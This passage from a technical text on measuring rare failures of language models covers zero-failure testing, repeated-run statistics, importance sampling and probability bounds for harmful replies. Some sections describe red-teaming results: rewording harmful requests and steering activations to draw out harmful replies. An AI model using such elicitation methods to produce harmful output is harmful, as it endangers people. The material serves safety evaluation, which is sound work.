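Butler and Finelli noted an exception to their argument for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. The test time is the time per test multiplied by the number of inputs in a mission, divided by the permitted chance of failure. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run a new input every tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing could show that it meets Butler and Finelli's mission requirement. They set this case aside because slow systems usually take longer to process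 each input, and because checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

Ashmore had more success with small control programs. His test environment ran 320 tests a second per core, so 32 cores could try every combination of three 8-bit numbers and three yes/no settings, about 134 million inputs, in under four hours. Checking results took most of that time, and the program alone could have run about a million times a second.

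Ashmore also argues that a rough figure is better than none. Suppose an accident happens if a mechanical part with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup, which has a failure rate of 10⁻², both fail. Engineers who assume that the program practically never fails will work on the mechanical part. But if they can justify only 10⁻² for the program, the program and its backup contribute 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as the part. He accepts that testing cannot produce such figures for every program, and that claims per hour of operation remain especially difficult.

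Language models can also run in parallel and faster than people use them. A limit of 10⁻⁶ failures per reply requires about three million replies without a failure. If each reply is 300 tokens long, a server producing 931 tokens a second, the speed of a small model in the LLM-42 trial, would need about eleven days, and twelve servers would need about one day. A limit of 10⁻⁵ would take a tenth of the time.

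The pharmacy would run into other problems first. At a minute per draft, its pharmacists would need 50,000 hours to label three million drafts, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. An automatic judge would be faster, but its mistakes could easily outnumber the failures. The pharmacy would also run out of queries, because its four weeks of logs contain only 2.8 million. A failure-rate limit of 10⁻⁷ would require ten months of traffic, and both the customers' questions and the assistant would probably change in that time.

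Faster testing does not make the hourly limits practical to verify either. At 4,167 drafts an hour, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows about one dangerous draft in four trillion. Testing a thousand times faster than real use would still take 342 years.

For agents, even a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per task is hard to establish by testing. If each task takes an hour, the 300,000 tasks required would take 1,000 copies of the agent twelve and a half days, which a large company could afford. It would be much harder to find 300,000 realistic tasks and check everything the agent did in each. A perfect score on the 500 software-repair tasks mentioned earlier would support an upper limit of only 0.6% on the failure rate.

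### Splitting the claim

Two modest claims can sometimes replace one that is too strict to test. Littlewood describes a complex safety system with a much simpler backup. If the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the backup has any fault at all, the two together fail on at most one demand in a million. The calculation assumes that failures of the main system are independent of whether the backup is faultless. Littlewood finds this more plausible than assuming that two imperfect programs fail independently.

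The pharmacy's staff already check the assistant's drafts. To show that at most one dangerous reply in a million reaches a customer, the pharmacy could test two claims: that at most 1 in 10,000 drafts is dangerous, and that staff miss at most 1 in 100 dangerous drafts. If each claim is established with 97.5% confidence, the combined claim has at least 95% confidence. Instead of three million drafts, the zero-failure tests would need 36,887 ordinary drafts and 368 dangerous ones that the company plants among the staff's normal work. The planted drafts would have to be as hard to spot as the assistant's own mistakes, and the company has only two of those to model them on.

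## Dividing the tests between different inputs and repeated runs

The pharmacy plans to run its assistant once on each of 78,000 queries. It could instead run the assistant ten times on each of 7,800 queries, which would give its pharmacists the same number of drafts to label. The second plan could provide much less evidence, because ten drafts for the same query tend to succeed or fail together. The size of the difference depends on how the assistant's failures are spread over the queries.

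### Two systems with the same failure rate

Suppose two systems both have an overall failure rate of 1%. The *uniform* system fails 1% of the time on every input. The *concentrated* system always fails on 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest.

Suppose one system always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the rest, while another fails 1% of the time on every input. A tester who runs each of 1,000 randomly drawn inputs once can't tell the two systems apart. Both fail about ten times, and any given number of failures is as likely for one as for the other. Running the same inputs again would reveal the difference, because the first system would fail on the same ten or so inputs and the second would usually fail on different ones.

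Users would notice the difference too. Someone who sends the uniform system the same query 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one failure. With the concentrated system the chance is 1%, but a user with one of the bad queries sees a failure every time.

The two systems also need different repairs. Developers can find the inputs that make the concentrated system fail and fix those failures, but the uniform system has no particular bad inputs to fix. If a check catches one of the uniform system's failures, a second attempt succeeds 99% of the time. Voting over several samples can also help the uniform system, but neither retrying nor voting helps the concentrated one.

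### Variance between inputs and within them

Suppose a tester draws N inputs from the operational profile, runs the system k times on each, and divides the number of failures by Nk to estimate p. The estimate varies from one test to the next for two reasons: the tester draws different inputs, and the runs on each input turn out differently. Its variance is

Var(p̂) = σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(Nk).

The *between-input variance*, σ_b², is the variance of q(x) across inputs. The *within-input variance*, σ_w², is the average across inputs of q(x)(1 − q(x)), the variance of a single pass-or-fail result on input x. The two add up to p(1 − p). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise, and notes that averaging over repeated runs reduces only prediction noise, which is why k appears only in the second term of the formula.

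The between-input share of the total is the *intraclass correlation*,

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²),

which is also the correlation between two runs on the same input. It is 0 for the uniform system and 1 for the concentrated one. For the shop assistant with three questions, σ_b² is 0.0042 and σ_w² is 0.0161, so ρ is about 0.21.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting ρ next to accuracy. They compare two results with 73% accuracy, and call the agent's behaviour consistent where ρ = 0.66 and unpredictable where ρ = 0.30. They suggest using ρ as a tiebreaker between agents of similar accuracy. That seems too simple, because ρ also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. The uniform system has the lowest possible ρ, yet it gives every user an acceptable answer 99% of the time.

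### The design effect

If all Nk runs were independent, the variance of the estimate would be p(1 − p)/(Nk). The true variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ,

which statisticians call the *design effect*. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the number of independent trials that would provide the same information. With 1,000 inputs, 10 runs on each and ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the 10,000 runs are worth about 1,220 independent trials. The tester has done ten times the work of a single pass for 22% more information. Even unlimited runs on these inputs would be worth only N/ρ = 1,250 trials.

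| ρ | 1,000 inputs, 10 runs each | 1,000 inputs, 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 independent trials | 100,000 |
| 0.2 | 3,571 | 4,808 |
| 0.8 | 1,220 | 1,247 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Measured values of ρ are often high. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the instructions. Leaving out two models with inconsistent settings, they found ρ between 0.59 and 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Most of these models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably lower ρ.

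Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their agents 64 times per question. They found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a collection of tasks for general-purpose assistants, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on questions that require combining several documents.

The design effect is easy to overlook. One formula in Mustahsan and colleagues' paper divides by the total number of runs as if they were independent, although a later formula correctly separates the two variances. With 64 runs per question and ρ = 0.66, the first formula would make error bars for new questions about 6.5 times too narrow. Zhou and colleagues found that treating their five runs per problem as independent made intervals about half as wide as they should be. With correct intervals, they could not distinguish between the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

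### Counting inputs when nothing fails

A tester who sees no failures can't estimate ρ. Every input has an observed failure rate of zero, so both variance estimates are zero, and ρ would be zero divided by zero. Seeing one or two failures helps little. The tester also can't rely on a published value from another benchmark, because those values come from tests with many failures, and rare failures may be distributed quite differently across inputs.

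Guessing can make a test too easy to pass. Suppose the limit is a 1% failure rate, and a tester runs 30 inputs ten times each and treats the results as 300 independent trials. The uniform system, which is exactly at the limit, passes this zero-failure test 4.9% of the time, as intended. The concentrated system passes whenever the 30 inputs include no bad ones, which happens 74% of the time.

The safe rule is to count inputs and ignore the extra runs. For an input with failure probability q(x), the chance of no failures in k runs is (1 − q(x))ᵏ, which is at most 1 − q(x). The average of 1 − q(x) over the profile is 1 − p, so the chance of no failures on any of the N inputs is at most (1 − p)ᴺ. The upper bound of 3/N is therefore valid for any ρ. For the concentrated system it is also the best possible bound, since repeated runs on an input always give the same result.

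If the pharmacy ran 7,800 queries ten times each and found no dangerous drafts, the safe rule would support a limit of about 1 in 2,600. Treating all 78,000 drafts as independent would suggest a limit of 1 in 26,000. Two customers who send the same question still count as two inputs, as long as the tester drew both at random from the profile.

When some runs fail, the tester can count an input as a failure if any of its runs failed, and apply the Clopper–Pearson formula to the N inputs. This is safe but sometimes very strict. With ten runs per input, the uniform system, which has a failure rate of 1%, would fail at least once on 9.6% of inputs. A tester who wants a less strict bound on p can decide in advance to use only the first run on each input.

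### When to buy inputs and when to buy runs

If new inputs cost nothing and the budget allows a fixed number of runs, one run per input gives the most precise estimate. With T runs in total and k runs per input, the variance of the estimate is (kσ_b² + σ_w²)/T, where σ_b² is the between-input variance and σ_w² is the within-input variance. This grows with k unless σ_b² is zero. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different kind of average over prompts and responses. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, where the between-input variance is five times the within-input variance, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

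Inputs are often the expensive part, however. If each new input costs c_input and each run costs c_run, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise estimate for the money comes from about

k* = √( (1 − ρ)/ρ × c_input/c_run )

runs per input. Suppose a company pays $800 to write and check each task for a coding agent, each run costs $2, and ρ is 0.74. The best number of runs is then about 12. Compared with a single run, 12 runs per task reduce the variance by nearly a quarter and add less than 3% to the cost. The pharmacy is in the opposite position. Its logged queries are free and its pharmacists' time is not, so it should use each query once.

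The formula requires an estimate of ρ, which a tester can't get from one run per input. In Zhou and colleagues' data, a pilot with two or three runs on half the problems predicted ρ on the other half to within about 0.1 on average.

More runs are also worthwhile when the tester compares two similar systems on the same inputs. The same questions tend to be hard for both, so much of the difference in difficulty cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other, leaving mostly run-to-run variation. Wang found this pattern in most comparisons between models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an ordinary comparison of two typical models can detect a difference as small as about 11 percentage points. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

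The pattern has exceptions. The job-search company Indeed tested five models on multiple-choice questions, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and calculated ρ for the difference between the two scores. On mathematics questions, ρ was 0.02 for Qwen 3 8B, which scored about the same either way, and 0.89 for Gemma 3 12B, whose score rose from 31% to 73% with reasoning. Repeated runs on the same questions would make the estimated difference much more precise for Qwen 3 8B, but only slightly more precise for Gemma 3 12B.

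Sometimes no more inputs are available, and testers can only add repeated runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compares agent configurations on a small number of tasks, with 2,160 runs per task. It calculates how many runs of each configuration are needed for their average score to reach a reliability of 0.8, where 1 would mean that all the variation in scores reflects real differences between configurations. If a single run has a reliability of 0.5, four runs are needed.

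If a tester cares only about the inputs already in the test, σ_b² no longer causes uncertainty, and repeated runs are the only way to improve the estimate. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore estimates "benchmark accuracy" separately from "generalized accuracy", which also covers similar questions outside the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) describes the agency's method, which also estimates how difficult each question is. An acceptance test needs the generalized figure, because customers will send inputs that were not in the test.

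### Resampling whole inputs

A tester who has run each input several times can calculate a sound interval without knowing ρ, as long as failures are fairly common. The method is the *cluster bootstrap*:

1. From the N tested inputs, draw N at random, allowing the same input to come up more than once.
2. For each input drawn, take all k of its results.
3. Calculate the failure rate of this artificial sample.
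4. Repeat the first three steps several thousand times. The middle 95% of the calculated rates is the 95% interval.

The method keeps the results for each input together, so the spread of the artificial samples reflects any correlation between them. Indeed compared it with alternatives in a simulation of a model with a known accuracy of 70%. With 200 inputs and five runs on each, the results over 2,000 simulated tests were:

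| What the method resamples | Intervals that contain the true accuracy | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Whole inputs | 95.2% | 0.059 |
| Inputs, then runs within each input | 98.9% | 0.078 |
| Inputs, with one run drawn from each | 100.0% | 0.127 |
| Inputs, with the most common answer from each | 0.0% | 0.089 |

The second and third methods give intervals wider than necessary. The fourth measures the accuracy of a system that votes over five answers, which is higher than the accuracy of a single answer. It would be the right method for a company whose product votes.

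Zhou and colleagues resampled both inputs and runs, which counts run-to-run variation twice, so their intervals should be slightly too wide. At their median ρ, the excess is only about 2.5% because there is little run-to-run variation.

The cluster bootstrap doesn't work for very rare failures. If no run failed, every artificial sample has a failure rate of zero, so the upper end of the interval is also zero. The tester then has to go back to counting inputs. All these methods also assume that runs are independent once the input is fixed. Broadwater warns that effects on the provider's servers can violate this assumption and make intervals too narrow. In an extreme case, a server might store its first answer and return it ten times.

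### What repeated sampling reveals

Even when repeated runs add little to an estimate of p, they can show which inputs are capable of failing. The experiment by Angell and colleagues, described earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, covered five models. The figures are the shares of the 313 harmful requests that drew at least one harmful reply:

| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
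| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affected the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more requests after about 1,000 samples per request. This can happen if one model has many requests with a small q(x) and another has fewer requests with a larger q(x). A request with q(x) = 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of counting towards the last column, and one with q(x) = 1 in 100 is almost certain to count. The column therefore measures how widely the risk is spread across requests, and a model with a higher figure could still have a lower average failure rate.

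Part of the difference between the columns may come from the change in temperature between greedy and sampled replies. All five models are small and have downloadable weights. Larger commercial models may behave differently, especially behind a provider's own filters.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, kept the settings the same and measured the average as well. They ran two small models on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, first five times each and then, in a separate test, 150 times each:

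| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate with 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

Increasing the number of runs per prompt from five to 150 left the averages almost unchanged but doubled the number of prompts known to fail for Qwen and more than tripled it for Gemma. Failure rates also varied widely between prompts. For Qwen, 14% of prompts failed at least once in five runs and 27% in 150. If every prompt had had a 7.5% chance of failing on each run, those shares would have been about 32% and practically 100%.

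Qwen failed in the longer test on 16% of the prompts it had handled correctly all five times. A developer who can't run every prompt 150 times can try to predict where these hidden failures will occur. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to do this using the five-run results and the prompts' wording and meaning. The 10% of apparently safe prompts that it ranked as riskiest contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's. Simply choosing the prompts most similar to known failures worked nearly as well for Qwen. Both methods help testers find faults, but a tester who selects the riskiest prompts can't treat them as a random sample when estimating p.

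Repeated runs on one wording also give little information about other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. They estimated each version's failure probability by importance sampling, which needs far fewer runs. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply from about 1 in a million to 19%. A tester who had spent the whole budget on the original wording would have thought the model was safe on that subject.

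### Consistency in agents

The consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues uses only the within-input part of the variance. It averages the score for a single task, given earlier, over T tasks, with p̂_t as the share of runs of task t that succeed:

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂_t − 1)², summed over all tasks.

Each term equals 1 − 4p̂_t(1 − p̂_t), so the score falls as the results on each task become more mixed. Their 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which released them between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 from GAIA and 26 from a simulated airline's customer service. (They left out 24 other airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them.)

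They also found that the newest models did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action across runs, but in a different order. Some were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed those tasks every time.

With only five runs per task, the score makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but its average score over five runs is 0.2. The low scores are therefore all the more striking. (An earlier preprint gave the calculation incorrectly, so the version published at the ICML conference in 2026 is the one to use.)

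The score is less useful for systems that seldom fail. With many runs, the uniform system would score 0.96 and the concentrated one 1, although the first spreads its failures evenly across inputs and the second fails only on certain inputs. The formula divides by the same maximum variance, 0.25, at every level of accuracy, even though an appendix to the paper describes the score as adjusted for accuracy. A buyer who cares how rare failures are distributed across inputs needs a different measure.

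### Claims about the share of bad inputs

A *two-level claim* has the form "at most a fraction r of inputs have a failure probability q(x) above τ". With τ = 10% and r = 1%, at most 1 in 100 inputs may fail more than 10% of the time. The claim would be false for the shop assistant, because 5% of its customers ask the voucher question, on which it fails 30% of the time.

Such a claim is better than an average when the same input comes back repeatedly, as in an automated process, or when a buyer wants to protect every group of customers. It also suits a product that lets users try again, since retrying is likely to keep failing only if q(x) is high for their query. The average is better for limiting the total amount of harm. A system can meet the claim above with an average failure rate of almost 11%, if 1% of its inputs always fail and the rest fail 10% of the time. Conversely, an average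 failure rate of at most p₀ guarantees only that q(x) exceeds τ for no more than a share p₀/τ of inputs. A buyer who wants to limit both the total harm and the share of inputs that often fail should ask for both claims.

The simplest test of a two-level claim accepts the system only if no run fails. An input with q(x) above τ fails at least once in k runs with a probability of more than 1 − (1 − τ)ᵏ. For τ = 10%, r = 1% and 95% confidence, the tester needs:

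| Runs per input | Inputs | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 10 | 459 | 4,590 |
| 50 | 300 | 15,000 |

Repeated runs reduce the number of inputs needed but increase the total number of runs. The uniform system would almost certainly fail all three tests, although each of its inputs fails far less often than the 10% limit. A fair test of such a system must allow some failures on each input. For example, the tester could run 317 inputs 100 times each and accept the system if no input fails more than five times. The uniform system would pass 84% of the time. The concentrated system, which is exactly at the limit of 1% bad inputs, would pass 4% of the time. This test separates two systems that no test of the average failure rate can tell apart, but it takes 31,700 runs.

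Angell and colleagues use the share of inputs above τ to predict the worst case in use. If the share is r, the chance that at least one of n new inputs exceeds τ is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. At r = 1%, that is 63% for 100 inputs. They estimated the share from 30% of their rewritten requests, and the predictions closely matched the results on the remaining 70%.

With access to a model's token probabilities, testers can sometimes bound q(x) without repeated runs. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a program that uses such bounds to classify a single prompt as risky or safe against a threshold. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) counts the inputs whose chance of success is provably above a threshold. Because its program never overstates that chance, the count can be too low but not too high. The count covers only the inputs examined, so a claim about all inputs requires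 sampling them at random and accounting for sampling error. If 299 randomly drawn inputs all clear the threshold, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of inputs in use fail to clear it.

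## Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about ten million ordinary runs. Several methods need far fewer. Some make failures more common during the test and correct for this afterwards, while others use the model's token probabilities or extrapolate from a small test. These methods help developers compare systems and find faults, but most can't replace the acceptance test because they can miss a whole kind of failure.

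### Importance sampling

The per-input failure probability q(x) is the sum of P(y | x) · f(x, y) over all possible outputs, where P is the system's output distribution and f is 1 for a failure. *Importance sampling* draws outputs from a different distribution, the *proposal* R(y | x), in which failures are common. Multiplying and dividing each term by R(y | x) leaves the sum unchanged:

q(x) = Σ R(y | x) · [P(y | x) / R(y | x)] · f(x, y).

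The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from R. A tester can therefore sample y₁, …, yₙ from the proposal and calculate

q̂(x) = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) · f(x, yᵢ), with w(y) = P(y | x) / R(y | x).

The ratio w(y) is the output's *weight*. If the proposal produces a failing output 1,000 times as often as the system does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is q(x), as long as the proposal can produce every failing output that the system can.

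Suppose a system gives one particular dangerous reply once in 10,000 runs, and the proposal gives the same reply in half of its runs. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 runs, the proposal gives the reply about 250 times, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 4.5% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need about five million runs for the same precision, and 500 ordinary runs would have a 95% chance of containing no dangerous reply.

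The precision depends on the proposal. The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · [Σ P(y | x)² · f(x, y) / R(y | x) − q(x)²],

which is large if the proposal seldom produces a failure that the system produces fairly often. The ideal proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as the system does. Every weight then equals q(x), and a single sample gives the exact answer. To build this proposal, a tester would have to know all the failing outputs in advance, so practical methods look for something close to it.

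### Making a model fail more often

Angell and colleagues build their proposal distribution from the model under test. They alter its activations, the numbers passed from one layer to the next, so that it gives harmful replies more often. A stronger alteration produces more failures but also makes the replies less like the original model's, so the importance weights vary more and the estimate gets worse.

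Two further settings bring the proposal closer to the original. The program can draw each token from a weighted average of the two models' probabilities, so the proposal can produce anything the original can. It can also use the altered model for only the first few tokens and the original for the rest of the reply. These later tokens leave the weight unchanged because their probability is the same in both distributions.

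The researchers choose the settings with the *cross-entropy method*, a standard technique for finding a good proposal. They generate replies with randomly chosen settings, keep the harmful replies, and weight them to represent the original model's failures. They then select the settings that give these replies the highest weighted average log probability. They do this with 10% of their harmful requests and use the resulting proposal for all of them.

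The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer. Estimating probabilities near 1 in 10,000 took about 500 samples. The method also worked for made-up facts and excessive agreement with the user, two faults that can appear in answers to harmless questions. It saved more samples for excessive agreement, which was rarer.

The saving is much smaller than in the example with a single dangerous reply, because a real model can word a harmful reply in many ways, and the weights of these replies vary widely. The researchers also had no exact probabilities to check their estimates against, and their comparison excluded any request that drew no harmful reply in 10,000 ordinary samples (73% of requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B). Their lowest estimates are therefore unconfirmed. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they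 estimated a probability of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Zero can't be right for a model that gives every possible output some probability, and a reworded version of the same request had an estimated probability of 14%.

### Failures that the proposal misses

An unbiased estimate can still be too low in nearly every test. Suppose a system can make two dangerous mistakes. It states a wrong dose with probability 9 in 100,000 and recommends a wrong medicine with probability 1 in 100,000, so q(x) is 1 in 10,000. The proposal recommends the wrong medicine in half of its runs but states the wrong dose in only 1 in 100,000.

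In 99.5% of tests with 500 runs, no wrong dose appears. The estimate is then about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true value, and its apparent standard error is only 4.5% of the estimate. In nearly all the remaining tests, one wrong dose appears with a weight of 9, and the estimate is about 1.8%, or 180 times too high. These rare overestimates make the average across tests correct, but almost every tester would get an estimate that is too low and have no reason to doubt it.

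A common precaution is to draw a fixed share of the outputs, say 10%, from the original system. No weight can then exceed 10, and the wrong dose turns up more often. (Averaging the two models' probabilities token by token gives much weaker protection for long replies. With equal shares, the weight of a 20-token reply can still reach about a million.)

Even this precaution doesn't reduce the number of runs needed for acceptance. If the altered model never produces a certain kind of failure, that failure can appear only in the 10% of ordinary outputs. Showing with 95% confidence that such failures occur at a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 300,000 runs, ten times as many as the zero-failure test. Importance sampling therefore saves runs only for the kinds of failure that the altered model produces.

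### Searching for the inputs that fail

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, left the model unchanged and chose different inputs. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000. They turned nine school mathematics problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They sampled between 4 and 24 answers to each problem and counted a failure if the most common answer was wrong.

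A single value in one blank often accounted for most of the failures. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio contained one cup of water, because the model wrongly converted cups into teaspoons. In a problem about a juggler, 82% of gpt-oss's failures occurred when 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. On another template, 81% of Gemini's failures occurred when the value was 35, and the model often got 35 × 43 wrong.

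The researchers use the cross-entropy method to find such values:

1. Give every value of every blank the same chance.
2. Draw a set of problems, run the model on them, and keep the ones it gets wrong.
3. Move each blank's probabilities a tenth of the way towards the values found in those failures, weighted to represent the original distribution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten rounds.
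5. Mix the learned distribution with the original one, draw problems from the mixture, and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

The weight of a problem is its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the mixture. The tester knows both probabilities, so the method needs only the model's answers and also works on commercial models whose parameters are secret.

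Kim and colleagues report needing up to 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling, a figure from Gemini on one template with 16 votes per problem. On the same template, the reduction was 2.8 times with eight votes and almost nothing with four. Among the 17 pairs of model and template with the most votes and the smallest share of the original distribution mixed in, the median reduction was 4.6 times. Voting removes many random errors and leaves the ones that particular inputs cause, which are easier to find. The researchers warn that the method may work less well for a system that gives a single answer. It would not help with the uniform system described earlier, which fails equally often on every input.

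These savings may also be hard to repeat. The researchers tried many sample sizes and reported the most efficient, but a tester with a new system would not know in advance which to use. They also reported only settings whose 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate in 98 to 100 of 100 simulated tests, a check that requires knowing the true rate. The search learns from failures, so it can't start if the first rounds contain none. The researchers therefore left out pairs of model and template with too few failures, although a buyer would be most interested in such reliable systems.

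The method distinguished between models with nearly perfect scores. On one template, gpt-oss failed on 0.025% of problems, Gemini on 0.033% and Qwen on 0.061%.

The pharmacy could use a simple version of the idea with its logged queries. Suppose 10% of queries mention two medicines, and the company expects these to cause 90% of the dangerous drafts. It could draw half of its test queries from this group and half from the rest, giving each query in the first half a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each query in the second a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the company is right, it can estimate the failure rate with 36% as many drafts as ordinary sampling needs.

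However, a zero-failure test would need more drafts. The company might be wrong about the cause, and all the failures might be in the other 90% of queries, which it now samples less often. A test of n drafts with no failures would then support a bound of 5.4/n instead of 3/n, so the limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 54,000 drafts instead of 30,000. No other division of the sample can improve on 3/n without an assumption about where the failures are.

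### Adding up the probabilities of outputs

A tester with access to token probabilities can multiply them to get the exact probability of any output. A program can then search the tree of possible outputs, in which each branch adds a token, and add up the probabilities of the failing outputs it finds. Any failures it missed would only increase the sum, so the sum is a certain lower bound on the failure probability q(x) and needs no confidence level.

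Nazeri and colleagues search the tree for harmful outputs. Their program scores each unfinished text by its probability and by how closely the model's internal activations resemble those for known harmful replies, then repeatedly extends the most promising one. Once a text is harmful, the program adds the probability of all its continuations to the bound and stops extending it. If the search misses harmful outputs, the bound is lower but still valid.

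In one experiment, Phi-4 was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and any reply that named one of three acids counted as a failure. Each method was limited to about 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling produced about 12 replies and no failures, which gave a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 0 to about 26–28% for the failure rate at a temperature of 1. The tree search found lower bounds on the failure rate of 2 to 3 in 100 trillion. For a similar request to Llama-3.2-3B, it found a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million.

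These bounds prove that the model can fail, but they are far too small to reject it under any ordinary limit. A low bound can't support acceptance either, because the search may have missed the most likely failures. A larger bound could justify rejection. If the pharmacy knew that one query made up 1% of its traffic, and a program proved that the assistant gave dangerous advice in at least 2% of its replies to that query, the overall failure rate would be at least 2 in 10,000, and the company could reject the assistant without further tests.

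The program also assumes that a harmful text stays harmful whatever follows. This is reasonable when the harm is a forbidden instruction, but not when it is a missing warning, because the draft may still supply the warning in its last sentence. The pharmacy could therefore label a draft only once it was complete.

*BEAVER* also calculates an upper bound. The program divides the total probability of 1 among outputs it has found acceptable, outputs it has found to be failures, and texts it hasn't yet resolved. If these shares are 70%, 5% and 25%, q(x) must lie between 5% and 30%. At each step, the program takes the most probable unresolved text. If the text is complete, the program labels it; if not, it runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The bounds are valid whenever the program stops. The method also works for missing warnings, because it can label replies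 after they are complete.

The researchers tested five models on three tasks, with 300 prompts for each. The prompts combined ordinary benchmark requests with instructions designed to provoke failures, and replies were at most 16 or 32 tokens long. They called a prompt "risky" if the model provably failed more than 10% of the time, "safe" if it provably gave an acceptable reply at least 90% of the time, and "open" if the bounds could not settle the question. The table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts in that order:

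| Model | Leaked email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

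The program settled most prompts for email addresses, where a few short replies account for nearly all the probability. For code, it left between 40% and 54% of prompts open. In a separate comparison on 50 prompts per task, the program found more risky prompts than the method of Nazeri and colleagues in every case, for example 47 against 20 for toxic text from Gemma-3-12B. The other method could not show that any prompt was safe. (The *BEAVER* researchers wrote the version of the rival method that they tested.)

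A "safe" prompt may still fail up to 10% of the time, and much stricter limits are impractical for most replies. For insecure code from Qwen3-4B, an average of 25% of the probability was unresolved after about 1,160 runs of the network per prompt, and 15% after about 6,100. If this trend continued, reducing the unresolved share to 1 in 10,000 would take about 15 more such steps, each multiplying the number of runs by about five. The pharmacy's drafts are also much longer than 32 tokens, so their probability is spread over even more possible texts.

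Ordinary sampling can also check a 10% limit with little computation, because a zero-failure test needs only 29 replies. At 32 tokens each, those replies take at most 928 runs of the network, while the program in *BEAVER* averaged 1,139 on insecure code. The main advantage of *BEAVER* is that its bounds for each prompt are certain, apart from labelling errors.

The researchers conclude from the 300 randomly drawn prompts, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of their email prompts are risky for every model. A buyer deciding whether to accept a model has to count every unresolved prompt as a possible failure. On toxic text, for example, Qwen3-4B's average failure rate over the 300 prompts is between 9% and 32%, so it would fail a limit of 5% but may or may not meet a limit of 10%.

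### How many replies before the first failure

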